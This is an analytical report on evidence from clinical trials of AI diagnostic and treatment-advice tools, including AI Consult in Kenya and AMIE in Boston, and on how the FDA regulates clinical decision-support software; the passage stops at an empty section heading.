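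The software predicted which patients were in danger but did not name a disease, so doctors still had to find out what was wrong. The result supports using such software to warn doctors about hospital patients who may be deteriorating unnoticed. It is much weaker evidence for software that names the disease in a clinic where hardly anyone is close to death. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a meta-analysis whose search ran to April 2026, describes the evidence on AI's effectiveness in heart care as inconsistent.

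In one stroke trial, four American stroke centres switched at different times to software that found blocked brain arteries on scans and alerted the team through a messaging app. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among 243 treated patients, surgeons began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software. Faster treatment should save brain tissue, but the trial was too small to show whether patients were less disabled.

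### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice tested an LLM tool in patient care. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship, and usually has no senior doctor to ask. The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the clinics' record software. When the officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or prescription, and moves on, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o for checking.

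The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still reject the advice. In one case, a clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic because of a red alert. AI Consult therefore covers treatment as well as diagnosis. Penda's staff tuned the alerts repeatedly because early versions required such complete medical histories that officers could not have kept up.

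*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision-support tool. Independent doctors read the notes and marked errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures imply diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% with it and 55% without.

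The improvement grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Clinicians also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Staff from Penda and OpenAI wrote the study. The error counts came from written notes, so a clinician who treated a patient correctly but wrote little down could appear to make more errors than one the software had prompted to write more.

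Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 of Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised the officers rather than the patients because an officer who used the tool with some patients could apply what they learned from it to patients seen without it.

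The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which group the patient was in.

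Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), though the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

#### Why the two figures disagree

The tool looks slightly harmful in the raw percentages but helpful in the adjusted figure, most likely because the clinics contributed different proportions of patients to the two groups. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients to the group without the tool and 90 to the group with it, while Zimmerman supplied 401 and 1,088. Clinics had only six or seven officers on average, so random assignment could easily give the tool to most officers at one clinic and few at another.

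If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with more patients at those clinics looks worse. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a result.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is rare | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

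The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but it appears to increase them when their figures are combined, because three quarters of its patients came from clinic A. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between officers, and it estimated a benefit at 14 of the 16 clinics. This result supports the explanation, but less strongly than 14 independent estimates would, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

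The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't show that the tool worked, because its range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A very large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted figure suggests a smaller fall, from 2.0% to about 1.5%. Detecting that would take more than 30,000 patients, on the same assumptions about statistical power and the grouping of patients by officer.

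#### Better notes and ignored alerts

The panel also reviewed 2,000 visits in detail. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. These are process measures, and part of the improvement may be only in the notes, because officers could copy parts of the tool's suggestions into them.

More specific checks showed less evidence of benefit. Among feverish patients who received antibiotics or might have needed them, officers with the tool got the decision right 42% of the time and those without it 46%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool also didn't clearly improve the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared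 with a cost of 4 cents for running the model, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Officers often did not fully follow the advice in the alerts, which partly explains the weak effect on patients. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573, and rejected it in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was clinically unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included every rejection, the officer had followed some or all of the advice in the other 484. Presumably, officers in these cases had often accepted the easy part of the advice and left out something important.

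Most patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. The doctors in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed within two weeks in only about one visit in fifty, so most of those errors must have caused no failure that a phone call two weeks later could detect. Some errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, may do harm later, which a 14-day trial would miss.

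Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, and a software fault briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less to improve than in an ordinary Kenyan clinic. The panel linked none of the hospital admissions or deaths to the tool, but there were too few to rule out a rare harm. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

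### Certified software that saved only time

A trial reported in September 2026 tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM designed for doctors. It already had a European CE mark, which allows its maker to sell it for medical use. Researchers randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease with or without it, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The comparison group could use any resource except LLMs. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

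In the trial described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), doctors using the AI tool Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for doctors without it. Before looking anything up, the two groups had scored 22.2% and 23.3%, so both improved by about the same amount. The trial had few doctors and cases, and could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The time saving was much clearer, as doctors took 94 seconds per case with the tool and 206 without it.

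A hospital might reasonably pay for software that gives equally good answers in half the time. But the doctors overestimated how good the answers were. Those with the tool were on average 57% confident in their diagnoses, although only a third were right, and doctors who reach a wrong answer faster may have less time to reconsider it. The time saving was also measured on short written cases, in which doctors didn't have to examine a patient or explain the result.

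An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found that students with an LLM were more accurate but slower, taking 505 seconds compared with 287 for those without one. The students may have spent longer reading the answers because they had more to learn from them, though the two trials also used different software.

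The average gain across such experiments is small. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 42 studies, in which LLMs improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. If doctors' scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor with an LLM would do better than about 59% of doctors without one. Most of the studies used simulated cases, and the benefit varied widely by medical field and model.

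### Why some trials found a benefit and others did not

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that how much AI helps doctors depends on the kind of task. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram or in the bowel by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that an LLM proposes in fluent prose may take as much thought as working it out from scratch. This would explain why AI that reads images has done well in trials while GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The review presents this as a hypothesis, and it fits less well with the French kidney trial, in which GPT-5 made clinicians much more accurate on cases just as open-ended.

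A simpler requirement is that the tool must be better than the doctor at something. Prof. Valmed alone was right in 33.3% of cases, no more than doctors using ordinary resources, so it could do little to improve their accuracy. GPT-5 was right far more often than the kidney specialists. Being better isn't enough, though, since GPT-4 alone also outscored the doctors in Goh's trial.

Trials also tend to succeed when a warning leads directly to something useful the clinician or patient can do. Taiwanese doctors could move a patient to intensive care, and stroke teams could start removing a clot. Han and colleagues describe a trial in which people with diabetes were more likely to follow through on a specialist referral if AI read their eye photographs immediately than if they had to wait for a person to grade them. In another trial, software identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who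 were at high risk of stroke, but doctors prescribed no more blood thinners than before. The Kenyan officers received plenty of good advice, but following much of it meant asking more questions, ordering more tests or changing the prescription in a visit that typically lasted 11 minutes.

Whether a trial succeeded depended partly on which outcomes researchers counted. In the Swedish trial, the software clearly increased the number of cancers found, but its effect on interval cancers was uncertain. In the Kenyan trial, the notes clearly improved, but the effect on treatment failure was uncertain. Common events give a trial far more information than rare ones. In the Taiwanese trial, more than 4% of the comparison patients died within 90 days, so 16,000 people were just enough to detect a reduction of a sixth. Only six patients died across both groups in the Kenyan trial, too few to detect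 an effect even if the tool had prevented half of all deaths.

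## Why diagnosis is tested apart from treatment recommendation

Researchers usually test an AI system's diagnoses before they let its treatment advice affect patients. One reason is that they can check a diagnosis against later findings, while the best treatment depends on many things besides the disease. A clinician also normally decides how to act on a diagnosis, and a test that combines diagnosis and treatment may not show which part failed. Testing them separately also lets a hospital increase the risk to patients gradually. There are serious objections to each of these reasons, and a study of Google's AMIE at a Boston clinic is relevant to most of them.

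### The AMIE study in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a large primary care practice from April to November 2025. *The Lancet* has since published the work, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

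Patients who had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the appointment. Their clinician, usually a doctor and sometimes a nurse practitioner, received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, which the researchers stored but did not show to patients or clinicians. The separation between diagnosis and treatment was not quite complete, because AMIE could tell patients who asked what next steps their clinician might want to discuss.

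A supervising physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped. The preprint reports three chats in which the supervisor added or corrected something, such as an operation date that AMIE had placed in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number as high as six.

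Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases and came first in 55.

Other doctors then rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans without being told which was which. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. The clinicians' plans were rated significantly higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

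With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the plans were equally safe. The raters also had some idea of each plan's source. They made a guess in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The clinicians had an advantage in the comparison because they could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. In most cases where they returned a survey, the clinicians had also read AMIE's transcript or summary. The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

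### Checking a diagnosis against later findings

A silent trial, in which a tool's output is hidden from the doctors treating the patient, can measure how accurate the tool's diagnoses are. If the tool diagnoses appendicitis, the surgeon or the pathologist can still find out whether it was right. But if nobody follows the tool's treatment advice, nobody learns how well it would have worked. Researchers can only collect opinions about the advice or count how often it agreed with the doctor's decision. Even if a doctor follows the advice and the patient recovers, another drug might have worked just as well.

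Treatment recommendations are hard to score because several plans may be defensible. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of management decisions on written cases. For each case, five experts revised a scoring sheet over several rounds and awarded points for every answer they considered reasonable. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), explains that a score of 40% on such a sheet is neither a pass nor a fail.

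Many diagnoses lack a firm reference standard too. For example, doctors diagnose migraine mainly from the patient's description, and no blood test or scan confirms it. In the Boston study, 52 of the 98 final diagnoses were presumptive, meaning no test had confirmed them. A clinician could have taken such a diagnosis from AMIE's list, and the reviewers would then have counted AMIE as correct.

Experts can also be quite consistent about management. The graders in Goh's management trial agreed on 82% of the answers, whereas the two doctors who graded the emergency diagnoses in the o1 study initially agreed on 54%, though the two teams defined agreement differently. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, across 100 cases. For actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate,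 the three ratings fell within a three-point range on a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time.

Such agreement makes a scoring sheet reliable, but it doesn't show that patients do best on the highest-scoring plan. Wu and colleagues also kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved the recommendations, which probably removed many of the cases on which specialists disagree.

Researchers can often strengthen a weak reference standard for diagnosis by ordering another test or waiting longer. The Boston team found that AMIE's accuracy was somewhat, but not significantly, lower for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed than for the rest. Waiting doesn't solve the problem for treatment, because a plan the patient never followed will never have a result.

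### What treatment depends on besides the disease

A tool could diagnose two patients correctly and still give one of them bad treatment advice, because the right treatment also depends on a patient's other illnesses and preferences. In *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems*, Andrew Parsons, a doctor who studies how physicians make treatment decisions, compares two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate tumour. One is otherwise healthy and chooses treatment because he cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat, and has seen a friend come out of radiation much weaker. His doctor recommends regular monitoring instead.

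The best next step also depends on what the health system can offer. Goh and colleagues describe a two-centimetre spot that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient's lung. The doctors might biopsy it at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or schedule a biopsy for later if the hospital can make sure it happens. A patient who dreads the procedure might have a PET scan first, and one with a short life expectancy might need only repeat scans.

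Treatment advice can be dangerous if it overlooks another of the patient's illnesses. A clinician interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) recalled an LLM that suggested a large volume of fluid for a patient with a kidney injury after heart failure. Fluid helps some injured kidneys, but too much can fill the lungs of someone with a weak heart.

Doctors who have the same facts sometimes disagree because they weigh values differently. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presented 25 physicians and 12 language models with 50 dilemmas that each had two reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. In 24 of the 50, neither option won the support of more than 70% of the physicians. The models were much more consistent with themselves than the physicians were with one another. When asked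 the same question ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases.

Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians. But a hospital that relied on one model would apply the same priorities to every patient, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities. The experiment used cases chosen because they were dilemmas, so it does not show how often such disagreements arise in ordinary care.

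For some diseases, however, the diagnosis practically determines the treatment. A program that identifies scurvy has in effect recommended vitamin C, and testing the recommendation separately would add little. Guidelines also specify the treatment of many common diseases, and AI can follow them well. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), specialists judged AMIE's treatments appropriate after the first simulated visit in 87% of cases, compared with 66% for primary care doctors. The researchers had based the scenarios on British guidelines that both AMIE and the doctors could consult.

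A tool can follow a guideline and still make mistakes with the prescription. The same team gave AMIE and the doctors multiple-choice questions about medicines. With reference material available, AMIE answered 73.8% of the easier questions correctly and the doctors 67.4%. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 57.9% and the doctors 47.8%. Evidence that a tool diagnoses well may be nearly enough when the treatment is as safe as vitamin C. Before surgery or a strong drug, doctors need to be surer of the diagnosis and to know that the tool can recognise patients who should not have that treatment.

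The Boston researchers say AMIE's plans were less practical and more expensive partly because it had no examination findings or medical records. It therefore had to consider more diseases, and ruling them out would take more tests. Access to records might improve its plans, but the study did not test this.

### The clinician between diagnosis and treatment

When a tool gives a doctor a wrong diagnosis, the doctor has several chances to notice the mistake, such as by talking to the patient or ordering a confirming test. If the tool recommends a drug, the doctor may only need to sign the prescription. In Boston, every patient already had an appointment with a clinician who would make the decisions, so a mistake on AMIE's list would not lead directly to treatment.

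But the patients saw the list before their clinicians did and could act on it by themselves. A patient may stop taking a drug after reading a frightening diagnosis, or cancel the appointment after reading a harmless one. Of the two patients who missed their appointments, one no longer had symptoms and the other was outside Massachusetts, where state law prevented a video visit. Their records showed no harm from the missed visits.

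As soon as each chat in the study ended, the supervisor talked to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors. People who use a chatbot at home don't have this protection. In the British experiment with the public, people who consulted an LLM chose the right course of action no more often than those who didn't, so a list of diagnoses without such a conversation may do little to help people act sensibly.

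AMIE's list probably affected the clinicians too. In 44 of the surveys they returned, they said they had read the transcript or summary, and in 57% of these they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did at the appointment. They may have asked better questions, or they may have fixed on a disease AMIE had suggested, a risk that some of the supervisors raised. The experiments with planted errors showed that doctors don't always catch wrong advice.

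A clinician's involvement justifies lighter testing of a diagnostic tool only if the clinician has the time and knowledge to disagree with it. Patients don't have this protection when software advises them directly, or when a clinic acts on an AI's reading of an eye photograph without a specialist looking at the photograph. Developers who rely on clinicians to catch mistakes need to test the tool with clinicians using it.

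### Finding out which part failed

Suppose that one tool identifies the right disease in 90 of 100 patients and recommends the right treatment for 80% of those 90. Another identifies the right disease in 80 of the 100 and recommends the right treatment for 90% of those 80. If a wrong diagnosis never leads to the right treatment, both tools recommend the right treatment for 72 patients. A test that counted only correct treatments would score them equally and would not show that the first needs better treatment advice and the second needs better diagnosis.

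A combined test can also miss a wrong diagnosis when the recommended treatment works anyway. A program might confuse one bacterial infection with another and recommend an antibiotic that happens to cure both. The test would detect the problem only when the program confused two infections that need different drugs.

Researchers can test the whole process from diagnosis to treatment and still score the two parts separately. Some would want the whole process tested because patients benefit from a diagnosis mainly through treatment. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) scored both parts in stroke cases. Physicians chose a treatment and classified the cause of the stroke, with and without AI support. With support, their odds of choosing the right treatment were 2.86 times as high, and their odds of classifying the cause correctly were 3.63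 times as high.

Scoring diagnosis and treatment separately works well on written cases, where it largely resolves the worry about hidden failures. With real patients this is harder, because doctors and researchers can't tell from a recovery or a death which piece of advice made the difference. For instance, AI Consult in Kenya commented on both diagnosis and treatment. If it had clearly reduced treatment failures, the researchers could not easily have worked out which comments were responsible.

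A trial could separate the effect of a tool's diagnoses from that of its treatment advice by comparing ordinary care, care with the diagnoses, and care with both. But the difference between the last two groups might be small, and detecting it could take thousands of patients. It is cheaper to test the diagnoses first and drop the tool if they are poor.

### Raising the risk in steps

Google tested AMIE on actors before patients. The Boston study then began with a pilot of ten patients, after which the researchers paused recruitment to read all the transcripts. The clinic's staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Withholding AMIE's plans removed another possible source of harm.

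The results justify a somewhat larger study, but they don't show that AMIE would be safe without supervision. Even if 3% of chats needed to be stopped, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a sample of 100. At that rate, using AMIE for all 1,452 urgent visits that the practice booked during the study would have produced about 44 chats that needed stopping. The study also could not test whether AMIE would send a patient to an emergency department in time, because no patient had to go to one.

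Slow testing can also harm patients. Wu and colleagues estimated that following an AI system's advice exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, while doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Someone who waits months for a specialist might be better off with imperfect advice now. The Boston study took seven months to complete 100 chats, and developers may replace a model before a long series of such studies is finished.

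However, patients rarely have to choose between AI and nothing. Wu and colleagues adapted their cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, so the original patients already had a doctor, and the fair comparison is with the care they would otherwise have received. Researchers can also test diagnosis and treatment advice separately but at the same time. The Boston team recorded and rated AMIE's plans while patients were using its diagnoses, with no added risk and hardly any added delay.

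### Is AI catching up on management?

On written cases, AI now scores nearly as high on management as on diagnosis. The gap was still wide when Goh and colleagues ran their management trial in late 2023 and early 2024. They gave 92 American physicians an hour for up to five cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case.

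Part of the gain came from longer answers. Wrong answers lost no points, and the gain fell to 3.7 points after the researchers adjusted for answer length. GPT-4 didn't noticeably change the risk of harm. Graders thought that 7.7% of the answers written with it could lead to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

GPT-4 helped with management in the later trial but had barely helped with diagnosis in Goh's earlier one. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, cautions that the two trials differed in their tasks and scoring, so the contrast doesn't show that LLMs are generally more useful for management. In the management trial itself, GPT-4 improved answers to the diagnostic questions by 12.1 points and answers to the management questions by 6.1, though the margins of error overlap.

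Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same management cases to o1-preview. The table shows the median scores on these cases and on the six unreleased diagnosis cases.

| | Doctors without AI | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis cases | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| Management cases | 34% | 42% | 89% |

GPT-4 scored 50 points lower on management than on diagnosis, but o1-preview scored only 8 points lower. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique published under the name allenlimd, argues that the management scores mostly reward long lists. One question offered 19 points across 22 items, and an abdominal CT scan earned one point, as did asking whether the patient had enough food. In another part of the study, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's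 disease, and graders still marked the plan as helpful.

The criticism is a good reason to distrust the 55-point lead over doctors, especially since different people graded the doctors' answers. It explains less of the improvement between models, because GPT-4 could also write long lists and scored only 42% on the same cases. Some of the 47-point rise therefore probably reflects better advice.

Newer models have also done well. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports scores out of 100 for choosing tests and for choosing the first treatment. Opus scored 90.3 for tests and 86.6 for treatment, Gemini 72.1 and 62.9, and physicians 66.9 and 61.2. All three scored lower for choosing treatment than for choosing tests, but the drop was smaller for Opus than for the physicians.

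*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most models were about as accurate as clinicians on basic cases but recommended unnecessary care more often. Superficial changes in how a patient's case was presented often made this worse. The same tendency could make a plan impractical and expensive, the weaknesses raters found in AMIE's plans.

Doctors also don't fully use good advice. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians wrote management plans with and without GPT-5.4. The AI improved their scores, but they still did worse than many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out useful recommendations from GPT-5.4. Including all of its recommendations would have raised their scores above the model's own.

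There is much less evidence from real patients. The best-known part of the o1 study used real emergency records, but Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that it tested second opinions on diagnosis, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". In the Boston study, AMIE produced plans for real patients, but nobody acted on them, so it is still unknown whether those patients would have done better or worse if their clinicians had followed the plans.

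## What regulators require before a tool is used

US law does not require a company to prove that its software can diagnose before it sells software that recommends treatment. The FDA reviews medical software according to what its maker intends it to do and how much harm a mistake could cause. Some software that advises doctors needs no FDA review. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a new way of assessing generative AI, which includes LLMs, but it has not changed its requirements. The European Union and Britain also mostly regulate diagnosis and treatment together. China bars AI from writing prescriptions in online care.

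### One definition for diagnosis and treatment

AI counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Congress narrowed this definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded some decision-support software, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The exemption covers advice on both diagnosis and treatment.

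Companies separate diagnosis from treatment by choosing what they claim a tool can do. The maker of LumineticsCore asked the FDA to authorise it for finding diabetic retinopathy, so the FDA had no reason to assess whether it could choose a treatment. The company would need a new authorisation to sell the same software for advising on eye injections.

Because regulation depends so much on what the maker intends a tool to do, general chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive, even though people use them to interpret symptoms. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the site that she considers interpreting symptoms one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

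### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). A company's route to FDA authorization depends on the device's class and whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker has to show | Usual clinical evidence for diagnostic software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those that resemble a device already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the older one | Often accuracy on past cases, sometimes a study of new patients |
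| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Usually a study of accuracy in the intended patients |
| Premarket approval | Class III | The same assurance, from a fuller body of scientific evidence | Nearly always a clinical study |

The FDA authorised LumineticsCore through the De Novo route in 2018, supported by a study of 900 patients. The maker of EyeArt, another retinal reader, could then use the 510(k) route by comparing its product with LumineticsCore. The first company to sell a new kind of tool therefore tends to face the hardest questions about evidence.

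None of the three routes automatically requires a randomised trial. For a diagnostic tool, "effective" usually means that it gives the right answer often enough, so a company can satisfy the FDA with evidence of diagnostic accuracy, level 2 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, without showing that patients did better.

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, MedTech Dive reported. Published evidence of clinical testing exists for far fewer. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56%. Only 2.4% of those studies were randomised. Some of the other devices may have had studies that their summaries left out, and a program that only sharpens an image may not need a clinical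 study.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the authorised devices used generative AI. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a product from the company UpDoc as an LLM function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may be compatible. Innolitics says the product's LLM handles the conversation while a fixed protocol works underneath, so the FDA may not count it as a generative device.

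The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets chosen companies bypass all three routes and collect data from patients without needing authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. This is a treatment, so the FDA evidently does not insist on starting with diagnosis, even in a pilot.

### The January 2026 guidance on decision support

The FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes which software the agency plans to oversee. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four criteria that Congress wrote into the law.

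| Criterion | An example that fails |
|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors | A program that looks for strokes on brain scans |
| 2. It works on medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines | A program that turns a CT scan into a 3D model for planning surgery |
| 3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement | An insulin calculator for patients |
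| 4. The professional can check the basis of a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | An alarm for sepsis or stroke |

The first criterion depends more on the form of the data than on the disease. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. A program that analyzes a scan is a device, but one that suggests follow-up based on a radiologist's written report may be exempt.

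#### Leniency toward a single recommendation

Under the third criterion in the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single, specific output instead of a list was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA has now dropped that language. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. It illustrates the policy with pairs of nearly identical tools.

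| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| Offers a differential diagnosis, or one diagnosis if the others are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
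| Drafts a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment | Also analyses the patient's PET scans |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain | Chooses one for back pain after an injury |

Diagnosis and treatment appear in both columns. The antibiotic example reverses the order that researchers favour, because the software becomes a regulated device when it starts to diagnose the infection. The FDA's leniency is also less secure than the exemption, because software in the left-hand column may still legally be a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules without waiting for Congress.

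According to the National Law Review, the FDA also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion. Urgency still matters under the fourth, since a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning.

#### What the fourth criterion asks of doctors

Two treatment tools in the guidance show how much the fourth criterion depends on documentation. Both search a database of clinical studies to rank drugs for a doctor. The cancer tool is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and points out which studies best match the patient. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device. A company could avoid FDA regulation of the depression tool by adding this information, without making its recommendations any more accurate.

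The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, which patients the data came from and how the software performed in clinical studies, but it does not check these descriptions before sale if the software is exempt. An LLM that reads a patient's notes and gives a family doctor a differential diagnosis could therefore reach the market without anyone at the FDA seeing an accuracy study, if the doctor has time to consider the answer and can understand the basis for it. The same LLM at an emergency triage desk would probably count as a device.

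Whether LLMs can meet the fourth criterion is debatable. They can give fluent reasons for an answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it. One of the FDA's examples fails partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation.

Doctors who are able to check a tool's advice may not do so. The guidance warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered the scores even of doctors trained in using AI. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether their software meets the criterion. A short trial with planted errors would test this more directly than reading the label.

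The guidance is firmer about emergencies. Software that detects sepsis from patient records and alerts staff is a device, even if it never analyses an image. Alarms of the same general kind as Epic's are now among those the FDA says it will focus on.

#### The missing guidance on clinical evaluation

The FDA has also withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, written with regulators in other countries. The guidance called for makers to show that the software's output has a recognised link to the disease, that the software processes its data correctly, and that the output is accurate and meaningful in the intended patients. The withdrawal did not change the law, and companies still need evidence, but they have lost one of the few general descriptions of what kind. The FDA's 29 January text on decision support still lists the withdrawn document among the agency's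 existing policies.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

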